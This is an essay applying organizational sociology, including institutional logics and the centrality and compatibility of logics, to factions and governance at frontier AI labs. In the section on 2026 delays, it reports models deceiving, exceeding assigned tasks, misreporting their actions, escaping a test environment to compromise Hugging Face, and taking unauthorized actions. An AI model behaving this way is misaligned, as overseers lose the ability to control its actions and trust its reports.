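# The organizational sociology of factions in AI companies

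## What a faction is, and what kind of organizations AI labs are

Organizational sociology studies how organizations work as social groups, including who holds authority, what members count as good work, and what happens when members disagree. One of its old questions is why organizations that combine different purposes, such as a hospital that has to heal people and also balance its books, tend to divide into camps, and why some of them then break apart while others last for decades. The same question applies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which combine scientific research, a declared public mission and a very large business. Groups of their employees have more than once left to start competitors.

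Four bodies of work are relevant here. Scholars of institutional logics study the rival ideas of legitimacy and success that an organization absorbs from society. Other researchers have studied scientists who keep their own professional standards while working under commercial managers. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman asked when unhappy members leave an organization and when they stay and complain. A more scattered literature covers organized employee protest and groups that leave together.

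### Telling a faction from a subculture

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Imagine one with 100 researchers.

A subculture is a group inside an organization with its own norms and standards of good work, whether or not it acts together. Suppose thirty people at an AI lab think nobody should release a model until someone has tried hard to break it. They also admire the same papers and dislike the same product launches. They are a subculture even though they have never coordinated anything.

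Now the thirty draft a joint demand that management delay the next release. That makes them a faction, meaning a group inside an organization whose members share an aim, know that they share it, and act together to change what the organization does. Thirty people who each privately want the delay but assume they are alone are not a faction, though one message in a chat channel might quickly make them one. Executives who coordinate to get a product out faster are also a faction, since a faction need not be small or rebellious.

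Management refuses, and twelve of the thirty leave together to found a company that will test models the way they wanted. This is a schism, in which a group leaves together over a disagreement to form or join another organization. If twelve researchers instead leave separately over the same year because competitors pay more, that is ordinary turnover.

Real cases are harder to classify, because people who plan a company together have legal reasons to keep quiet about it while still employed, and people who leave for money may prefer to talk about principle. Many departures probably involve both motives. When a dozen people from one lab join the same startup over six months, calling it a schism is a claim about coordination and motive, and outsiders rarely have good evidence of either.

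That leaves the eighteen who signed the demand and stayed. Cohesion means that members stay and keep cooperating despite disagreement. If the eighteen keep arguing in meetings and sharing their code and results, the lab has held together. If they have gone quiet, it's hard to know whether it has, because management may have persuaded or frightened them, or they may be waiting for their shares to vest.

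### Who controls the labs

What a faction can achieve depends partly on who controls the company, because that determines whom the faction can appeal to. The governance of AI labs has changed quickly, and descriptions from even a year ago are often wrong.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh interests beyond those of shareholders. A nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's entire board. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, put the Foundation's stake in early 2026 at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation's stake was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's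 Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). As a first step toward listing on the stock market, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors is separate from its 26% share of the stock, so Ebrahim seems to go too far in saying that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. Ebrahim's stronger objection is that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so the people who are supposed to supervise the company are mostly supervising themselves. An OpenAI employee who wants to go over management's head can go to the nonprofit board, but would find nearly the same people there as on the company's board.

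Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is also a public benefit corporation, but its structure is more elaborate. Under its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. The buyers got very little voting power. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google hold shares with no vote except where the law requires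 one.

According to Lichtenberg, if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their share, it is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' holding company for 90 days. So a deadlock among the founders would give their deciding vote to outside investors, and founder control would end if enough of them left. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust would then run the company. Until then, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would give staff a formal influence that is unusual in a listed company.

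Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its membership supports this view. The four sitting trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may well be excellent trustees, but a safety researcher with a technical complaint would have to explain the background to them.

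In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg describe OpenAI as an income-generating company whose surplus can pay for its parent's charity, and Anthropic as a company that exists to carry out the mission itself. OpenAI's managers can therefore defend a controversial defense contract as a way to fund charity. Anthropic's managers can't easily do that, and have to argue that the contract itself fits the mission. If this is right, disagreement over the same contract should be harder to settle at Anthropic. Eldar and Ørberg wrote in April, though, before Anthropic had public shareholders.

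The other labs have simpler arrangements, mostly with one or two people at the top.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, effectively control it through shares with extra votes. Meta's AI division, which the company reorganized in 2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs, answers to Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through the same kind of shares.

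xAI no longer exists as a separate company. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026, and it took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. SpaceX went public in between. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out a class of shares with ten votes each, through which Musk can elect a majority of the board, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*, puts Musk's share of the votes at about 84%. Talks on a merger with Tesla were under way in late November, so even this may not last.

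Thinking Machines is the smallest of the six. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in early 2025 as a privately held public benefit corporation and hired many of its first employees from OpenAI. According to press accounts of its first fundraising, Murati had a deciding vote on the board.

A faction at Meta or SpaceX that fails to convince one particular person has no one else to appeal to inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second body with a legal duty to the mission, however independent that body may be.

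### Why ask sociologists

Lawyers have studied these structures closely, and their work shows the limits of legal analysis fairly well. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". In their account, the pressure comes through shareholders. A bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by making it "dirtier". Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Boards anticipate this and make the company dirtier themselves to keep control. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their governance to prevent this by taking power away from shareholders.

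*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the labs protected themselves against the wrong people. AI companies are unusually dependent on scarce researchers and on suppliers of computing power, and they have given both groups a stake in future profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push the labs toward profit whatever the charter requires. Its main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reversed itself within days after employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft.

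But *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers, some with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, who use the same leverage to make their employers more cautious. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. They may be overstating their role a little. People tend to overrate their own influence, OpenAI's spokesperson credited the change to what the company was seeing in its technology, and Curi's own sources add that executives were adapting to a political backlash anyway. Still, these well-paid employees had a stake in the company's profits and were asking for things that could cost it money.

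So "the staff" isn't one actor with one interest. A share register shows who can vote, but not which employees will act together or what they will want when they do. Sociologists study questions like these. The labs' history also resembles the cases on which sociologists built their theories. Curi notes that many of these companies began as idealistic research labs with scientific cultures that prized openness. OpenAI once told the US tax authorities that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it now sells products at enormous scale. Hospitals, universities and charities that took up commerce have been through something similar. This resemblance is a reason to try the theories on AI labs, though it isn't evidence that they fit.

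### What anyone can know from outside

Court records are among the best evidence, because people testify under oath and lawyers can compel the release of internal messages. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, and the case has made public emails and depositions about its early years. But each side picks the documents that help it. Securities filings are reliable on formal control, since a company is liable for misstatements in them, but they are nearly useless for learning about personal conflicts.

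An open letter is close to direct evidence of a faction, because it is a joint demand that gives the signers' names or at least their number. But the signers may not all work at the same lab. More than 1,000 people at several companies backed the 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the means to slow AI development deliberately. The petition shows coordination across the industry, but it doesn't show that any one lab contains an organized group of a particular size, or tell us what the people who didn't sign thought.

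Resignation statements usually give one person's reasons, written for an audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. His case is more informative than most because, as Curi reports, several colleagues still at the company endorsed the criticism. Press reports show more of what happens inside a company than any other evidence, but they rely on anonymous sources with their own purposes. Sometimes they don't establish what kind of event took place. When OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information, while Curi presented the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate, and both accounts could be true.

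There are also a few interview studies, mainly of people who work on AI ethics across the technology industry. No one appears to have published a systematic study of factions from inside a frontier lab. Such a study would need to include quiet employees as well as vocal ones, and follow them long enough to see who left. Without one, nobody knows how often disputes in these companies end in a compromise that never reaches the press. The public record almost certainly makes the labs look more prone to splitting than they are, because the press is more likely to report a split than a settled dispute.

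Most of what outsiders do know comes from a fairly short list of episodes.

| Date | Company | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google | Staff letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract |
| 2020–2021 | OpenAI | Group departure and founding of Anthropic |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Firing and return of Sam Altman |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Resignations of the leaders of the Superalignment safety team |
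| June 2024 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | "Right to Warn" open letter |
| 2024–2026 | xAI | Successive departures of co-founders |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Launch of Thinking Machines by former staff |
| November 2025 | Meta | Yann LeCun's announced departure to found a company |
| January 2026 | Thinking Machines | Return of co-founders to OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Several labs | "Pacing the Frontier" petition |
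| September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon's public criticism after resigning |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Firing of three employees |

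## Institutional logics and how to identify them in an AI company

An institutional logic is a socially shared set of beliefs and practices that defines what counts as a good reason, legitimate authority and success. Suppose the head of sales at an AI lab wants to release a model in March because customers are waiting, while a safety researcher wants to hold it until it passes a particular test. They might agree on every fact about the model but disagree about which facts should decide the release and who has the right to decide it, so more data won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. Each may also find allies fairly easily, because colleagues who share a logic already accept the same kinds of argument. Logics are therefore one possible source of factions.

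### What a logic is

The sociologists Roger Friedland and Robert Alford gave the idea its most influential form in a 1991 essay. Thornton and Ocasio explain in *Institutional Logics*, a 2008 handbook chapter, that the pair rejected both theories that start from self-interested individuals and theories in which social structure leaves individuals little to decide. Friedland and Alford proposed that each core institution of Western society (the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the family and religion) has a central logic. A logic gives people goals, acceptable ways to pursue them, and a sense of who they are. People live in several institutions at once, so they can use the logic of one against that of another. For example, an employee who turns down weekend work to attend a child's birthday party is using the logic of the family against the employer's.

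Most researchers now use a definition that Thornton and Ocasio published in a 1999 article. They defined logics as historical patterns of practices, assumptions, values, beliefs and rules, through which people make a living, organize their time and give meaning to what they do. This definition includes practices as well as beliefs. If everyone at an AI company believes in safety testing but no test result has ever changed a decision, the company has the beliefs of a safety logic without the practices.

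The same 1999 article studied American publishers of college textbooks and scholarly books. Over time, an editorial logic, in which professional judgment about books mattered most, gave way to a market logic. *The Institutional Logics Perspective* (Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury, 2015) reports that the factors that predicted a change of chief executive also shifted. Publishers bought other companies about as often as before, but the meaning and consequences of the purchases changed. The same act can therefore belong to different logics, so counting how often AI labs delay their models wouldn't show why they do it.

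### The ideal types

Sociologists compare logics using ideal types, which are deliberately simplified pure cases that no real organization matches exactly. Thornton listed six in 2004: family, religion, state, market, profession and corporation. In 2012 Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury added community as a seventh. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) reproduces the older, six-column table. The table below includes the four columns and four rows from it that are most useful for AI labs.

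| | State | Market | Profession | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Democratic participation | Share price | Personal expertise | Market position of the firm |
| Source of authority | Bureaucracy | Shareholder activism | Professional association | Top management |
| Source of identity | Social and economic class | None (it is "faceless") | Quality of craft, personal reputation | Role in the bureaucracy |
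| Basis of strategy | Increase the community's good | Increase profit | Increase personal reputation | Increase the size of the firm |

The market and corporate logics are easy to confuse. A manager who builds up a large division that loses money follows the corporate logic but violates the market logic. In a lab, "investors expect this revenue" is a market reason to release a model, and "the chief executive has decided" is a corporate reason.

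The logics left out of the table can also apply to a technology company. In the family logic, legitimacy rests on unconditional loyalty, and some employees stay with a founder for roughly that reason. In the religious logic, authority comes from the charisma of a priesthood. The community logic relies on mutual cooperation. Thornton and colleagues give the example of early California savings associations, which lost ground to more bureaucratic competitors.

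Safety has no column of its own. Sarkar and Faik write of a "safety logic" without saying where it comes from. Here the phrase means the view that a developer should hold back a model until it meets a technical standard of safety, even if that costs sales. This looks most like a professional logic, since it rests on expertise and pride in careful work. But alignment researchers, unlike doctors and lawyers, have no professional body that can end a member's career. A lab's safety team usually gets its power to stop a launch from top management, which is the corporation's source of authority. If management withdraws that power, the team still has its own standards but no body to enforce them. It can try to persuade the executives, or its members can leave.

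### Three ways of finding a logic

Sarkar and Faik apply the theory of institutional logics to the decisions that shape how AI models behave, such as whose judgments to train on and which risks to test for. They take three methods from the organizational researchers Reay and Jones.

In pattern matching, the researcher starts from the ideal types and asks, row by row, which column a decision resembles. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework is a good example. According to AiNews, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's risks and makes recommendations to the leadership. The group assesses the evidence as experts, which suggests the profession, but top management decides, which suggests the corporation. This mixed result is more informative than a single label because it shows where a dispute is likely to start.

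The second method is to choose phrases that stand for each logic, then count how often they occur in policy documents, press releases and internal messages. Sarkar and Faik suggest "return on investment" for the corporation, "value for money" for the market and "fairness metrics" for the profession. One study that Thornton and colleagues discuss tracked the language of science and the language of care through 95 years of American medical education.

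Word counts can mislead because people choose their words for an audience. Another study in the same review found that architects mixed the vocabularies of business, profession and state to appeal to different clients. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes using "market-like forces" to spread safe practices and compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. A word count might well classify this passage as market logic, though it is about how to make AI safer. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, which a word count could not verify.

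In pattern induction, the researcher interviews and observes people without fixing categories beforehand, then identifies the logics from how they explain their decisions. This is probably the best method for AI labs because safety fits none of the standard logics. It is also the hardest to carry out, since a lab would have to give the researcher access.

### Hybrid and hijacked logics

A company may talk about safety because safety guides its decisions, or because such talk is useful. Sarkar and Faik call the first case a hybrid logic, in which more than one logic shapes an organization's criteria, practices and lines of accountability. In a hijacked logic, the organization uses the language of a secondary logic to persuade people but still makes its decisions according to the dominant one. Their example of a hybrid is a restaurant that has to cover its costs while continuing to hire disadvantaged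 young people under a government program.

Before judging whether hijacking has occurred, an analyst should set aside decisions in which the secondary logic could not have applied. Sometimes rules forbid applying it, as when a lab can't consult the public about a test because disclosing the details would endanger national security. In other cases applying it would make no sense, as with a community consultation on a low-level numerical setting in a training run. The absence of community influence on such decisions is not evidence of hijacking.

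For the decisions that remain, Sarkar and Faik propose three indicators. The first is durability, which means that the secondary logic persists even when it is inconvenient. The second is integration, which means that it shapes core practices such as evaluation and governance. The third is a coherent way of resolving conflicts between the logics, for example by giving different people clearly separate responsibilities.

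The paper tries the indicators on a hypothetical university that buys an AI tutoring system, not on a lab, and says that a real case would need its own study. It classifies the university's mix of professional and market logics as a hybrid, partly because the contract with the vendor is long. But a long contract shows that the purchase will last, and is little evidence of whether teaching standards will constrain it. The paper also cites the market pressure behind the purchase as evidence of integration, but that is evidence of the market logic, not the professional one. In the same example, the university tells the public that the system will complement human tutors while its internal plans mention savings on graduate students' labor, which looks a lot like hijacking. The indicators are still reasonable questions to ask, but two careful people could easily get different answers from them.

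### Two costly delays in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) relayed a report that the model had been due in October, in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had seen high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested how well it stayed within authorized limits and how well it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

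Two months later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the stated reasons were better security for the files that contain the model and better alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects that included alignment.

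OpenAI's decision followed earlier pauses there and at Anthropic, which is some evidence that the safety logic in these companies is durable. In July, OpenAI said its models had escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a big one on August 28, saying the run had met new safety and security requirements. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a halt of several weeks to Anthropic's riskier training environments, also after security incidents.

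But in February, Anthropic weakened a promise to stop developing new models if they outpaced its safety measures, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported. Nine months later it delayed a model anyway. This sequence makes more sense if Anthropic's leaders take safety seriously but want to decide case by case what it requires than if a logic is a fixed rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

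AI labs may be moving toward a standing arrangement, though so far there are only proposals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own data and welcomed shared measures but pointed out drawbacks of the text-prediction measure.

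Integration is easier to see. OpenAI has described a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that models must go through before its own staff can use them. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people is also stronger evidence than talk, though managers could move them back.

The evidence for a hybrid is weakest on Sarkar and Faik's third indicator, mechanisms for resolving conflicts. OpenAI's 2025 framework did include a written rule for one kind of conflict, under which OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This rule might count as such a mechanism, but it sets out when safety may give way to competition. Anthropic's February change left more to its leaders' judgment. Employees at either company who lose an argument about safety lose to particular executives and can hope to win the next one, which gives them some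 reason to organize.

### What the delays might mean

Two decisions suggest that safety is a real constraint on AI companies. OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away and named the tests behind the decision. Anthropic slowed its most important project without a scandal forcing it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. If safety were only a sales pitch, the companies could have made it with smaller sacrifices.

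But the market logic can also explain both decisions. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product, and a business customer might reject it without having any view on AI safety. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the labs may be sincere about slowing down but argues that extra time would also help them strategically. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race for the most capable model is the best sales pitch. Both wrote in September, before either decision, so they did not devise the market explanation to fit the decisions. However, they were discussing the general call to slow down, not these two models.

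Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below their $83 offering price the week before, according to Reuters figures that Parekh relayed. The table gives share price as the market's source of legitimacy, so the rise fits the market reading. But it is weak evidence, because Amodei's essay also proposed legislation and other measures, one morning's trading is noisy, and a company can benefit from a decision it made for other reasons.

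The size of the sacrifice is also disputed. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they consider a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay and makes up much of the lost time. The forecasters expect a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. If Anthropic kept that up throughout a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These figures suggest that Anthropic gave up less by delaying training than it might seem. The delay could still have been sincere, since its stated purpose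 was to gain time for security and alignment work.

A third reading treats the delay as part of a race. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. On this view, sorting the company's actions into fast ones that serve the market and slow ones that serve safety would be a mistake, because both belong to one plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a less systematic account, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice. This is probably the fairest summary of the public record, and it fits a hybrid in which neither logic always determines what the company does.

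### The Pentagon and the logic of the state

The state's logic reaches a lab mostly from outside, through regulators and government customers. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense made demands about the use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic refused. In the table's terms, defense officials can argue that they should decide how the country defends itself because they answer to an elected government. Anthropic can reply that it better understands what its models can safely do, which is a claim based on expertise. Both sides could be sincere, and testing the model would not settle which of them has the right to decide.

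The market response to the refusal was mixed. Eldar and Ørberg noted in Bloomberg Government that a company that turns down government work risks losing revenue and strategic position, and that some of Anthropic's investors and customers are themselves involved in defense projects. But Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's app went to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. The downloads are weak evidence that the company refused in order to sell more subscriptions, since executives could hardly have counted on them, while the possible loss of government business was obvious.

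Anthropic refused the Pentagon without rejecting the state's logic altogether. In the November essay, Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, supports export controls, and wants the government to help set the pace of AI development. So one employee could favor a military contract because democracies need strong defenses, while a colleague opposed it because the models weren't safe enough for the job, and both could quote the chief executive. Sarkar and Faik would say that the company has absorbed the state's logic only if that logic changes how it makes decisions, which an essay can't show.

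### When would an attribution be wrong?

A skeptic could fairly complain that it is too easy to find a logic to fit any decision. If a lab delays a model, we can credit the safety logic, or the market logic if the delay was good for business. If it defies the government, we can credit professional expertise, or perhaps marketing. *Are Logics Enough?*, by Purdy, Ansari and Gray, makes a similar complaint about the whole field. Researchers treat logics as fixed constraints when they write about society and as flexible tools when they write about individuals. They also keep finding new ones, including an editorial logic, an aesthetic logic and a logic of love, and rarely explain how these relate to the original six or seven. Purdy and colleagues worry that the approach has become "all things to all people", a criticism that also applies to the safety logic.

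Their alternative is to study framing, meaning how people present a problem to make some features stand out, and how a particular frame spreads. In their example, self-defense can justify both owning a gun and having fewer guns around. "Pacing" may work similarly in AI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the frontier companies had all settled on this "more anodyne term", and that none of the slowing down amounted to stopping. A safety researcher can take pacing to mean caution, and an investor can take it to mean an orderly schedule. Framing could therefore help explain how people with different logics come to sign the same letter, which a theory of separate logics doesn't explain very well. It is less helpful on whether a company would accept a loss for safety.

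The better response to the skeptic is to say beforehand what evidence would count against attributing a logic. The publishing study could do this because it covered a whole industry over many years. If a market logic had not taken hold, the factors that led publishers to replace chief executives should have stayed the same, and at a few firms the market logic did not appear. An equivalent study of AI labs would list every model they considered releasing, including those released on time, and compare how well test results and competitors' launches predicted the delays. Only the labs have that information. Even with it, a researcher would have only a handful of companies and a few delays to compare.

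Some single cases are still more informative than others. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a poor test because the model's faults would have bothered customers as well as safety researchers. OpenAI's decision to hold back training runs in August is a somewhat better test because customers never see a training environment, although the company had just had an embarrassing incident and had a reputation to protect. The most informative case would be a model that customers would love but that has a safety fault they would never notice. If a lab repeatedly released such models, it would be hard to argue that a safety logic constrains it.

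Anthropic said it needed a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next model, and what it does next will help test whether safety explains the delay. If it begins in January as planned and can't say what the standard was or how it met it, the safety explanation will look weaker. The market explanation will be much harder to defend if Anthropic extends the delay because it hasn't met the standard, even though a competitor has pulled ahead and the share price has fallen.

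## When two logics in one organization lead to conflict

Even if both safety and commerce guide decisions at an AI lab, its employees don't have to fight over them. Some organizations combine two logics for decades in relative calm, while others have infighting or break up. Management scholars Besharov and Smith (2014), in *Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations*, tried to explain the difference with two dimensions.

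### Centrality and compatibility

Centrality is how far an organization treats more than one logic as essential to its core work. Compatibility is how far those logics imply consistent actions. A hospital's gift shop follows a commercial logic, but surgeons don't have to think about it, so centrality is low. If the hospital starts paying surgeons for each operation, the commercial logic becomes part of the core work and centrality rises. Compatibility then depends on whether the operations that bring in money are also the ones patients need.

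The two dimensions give four kinds of organization. The table follows the account in *A Scoping Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Institutional Recognition*, which applies the framework to how American medical and other health schools reward work on teaching.

| | Low compatibility | High compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| High centrality | Contested: extensive conflict | Aligned: minimal conflict |
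| Low centrality | Estranged: moderate conflict | Dominant: no conflict |

In a contested organization, two camps want opposite things, and the organization couldn't run without either. An estranged organization has the same disagreement, but one logic is clearly in charge, and supporters of the other lose most of the arguments. An aligned organization needs both logics, and they mostly lead to the same decisions. In a dominant organization, the second logic is marginal and doesn't conflict with the main one. How much an organization needs both logics and how much they conflict are matters of degree, so many organizations fall between these types.

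Suppose a lab has a small safety team that everyone ignores, and management gives it a veto over releases. Under this framework, the lab has moved from estranged toward contested, so we should expect more conflict after the reform. Conflict in a lab may therefore be a sign that safety has started to matter there.

Besharov and Smith attribute the centrality and compatibility of an organization's logics to its wider field, its own practices and its individual members. Managers have the most control over hiring. According to the scoping review, an organization that keeps recruiting people who hold the weaker logic, and trains newcomers in it, can make that logic more central, though this may take years. New funding or a new regulation can have the same effect from outside. Managers can also lower centrality by putting the two logics in separate departments, or raise compatibility by creating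 practices that satisfy both.

Centrality and compatibility can change separately. Eriksson, Levin and Nedlund (2021), in *Centrality and compatibility of institutional logics when introducing value-based reimbursement*, conducted 41 interviews at four Swedish spine clinics after the regional authority began paying them one sum for an operation and a year of aftercare. The clinics now had to pay when a patient saw a physiotherapist elsewhere, and managers and surgeons began to give physiotherapy more attention. But some physiotherapists were told to stop referring patients to outsiders, and they struggled to justify the higher cost of better treatment. Physiotherapy had become more central without becoming much more compatible with how the surgeons ran the clinics.

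### Goals, means and people who care

Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos argued that conflicts over goals are harder to handle than conflicts over means, because people can't deal with them without admitting that their basic values differ. They built this difference into a 2010 model of how organizations respond to conflicting demands, which they revisited in *When worlds keep on colliding* (2021). For example, two researchers who agree that an AI model must be safe, but disagree about which test to use, can run both. Another test won't help if one of them thinks the company exists to make AI safe and the other thinks it exists to sell AI.

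Later research mostly supports them on goals. Capo (2025), in *The U‐shaped effect of logic multiplicity on organizational performance*, reports that differences over goals typically cause harsh conflict, while findings about means are mixed. Some disputes over means are bitter. Raynard (2016), in *Deconstructing complexity*, gives the example of drug abuse treatment in the United States. Everyone wanted patients to recover, but mental health services tried to change how patients coped with stress, while drug treatment services demanded abstinence. Raynard concludes that the most important factor is whether obeying one demand makes it impossible to obey the other.

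Pache and Santos also asked whether each demand has advocates inside the organization. If no employee cares about a regulator's demand, managers can comply on paper and carry on as before, but employees who believe in the demand will notice. So when a lab hires alignment researchers partly to reassure the public, they are the people most likely to object if reassurance was all the lab wanted. The worst case is a conflict over goals in which both sides have advocates of similar strength.

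### How organizations cope with two logics

In 1996 the musicians of the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra went on strike. Mary Ann Glynn, who published a field study of the dispute in 2000, found that musicians and administrators disagreed about what the orchestra was. The musicians saw it as an artistic institution, the administrators saw it as an economic one, and each profession wanted money spent accordingly. Smith and Besharov (2017), in *Bowing Before Dual Gods*, cite the orchestra as a case where these differences lasted and became especially difficult during pay negotiations. A strike probably makes two camps look further apart than they usually are, but the professional difference existed before this one.

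An orchestra can't avoid this conflict through hiring, because it needs trained musicians, but a microfinance lender has more choice about whom it hires. In 2010 Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two Bolivian lenders, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, both of which combined banking with development work. BancoSol hired people with experience in one field or the other, and they formed competing groups. Los Andes hired people with little work experience, trained them to concentrate on running the operation well, and avoided much of the conflict. Any two organizations differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that hiring made the difference, but the explanation is plausible.

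AI labs could copy Los Andes only in part. Even someone with a new doctorate in machine learning has spent years learning what other researchers admire. And a lab that refused to hire anyone experienced in alignment research or software sales would have trouble doing either.

Pache and Santos described another way to handle conflicting logics in a 2013 study of four French social enterprises, which gave work to unemployed people while selling goods and services. These enterprises took some practices intact from commerce and others from social welfare, which Pache and Santos called selective coupling. They did this instead of watering down both logics or pretending to follow one while following the other. An AI lab would be doing the same if it copied its pay scales from technology companies and its rules for dangerous experiments from university biology.

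They found that the enterprises with commercial origins, which had less legitimacy in the field, strategically adopted social welfare practices to gain acceptance. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about assuming that a company with many visible safety practices cares most about safety, since it may instead be the company with the most to prove.

Smith and Besharov also summarize studies that point to more modest remedies. French social enterprises benefited from regular occasions for employees responsible for the social and commercial sides to work through their disagreements. At a natural foods retailer, managers who valued both sides could calm frontline workers who valued only one.

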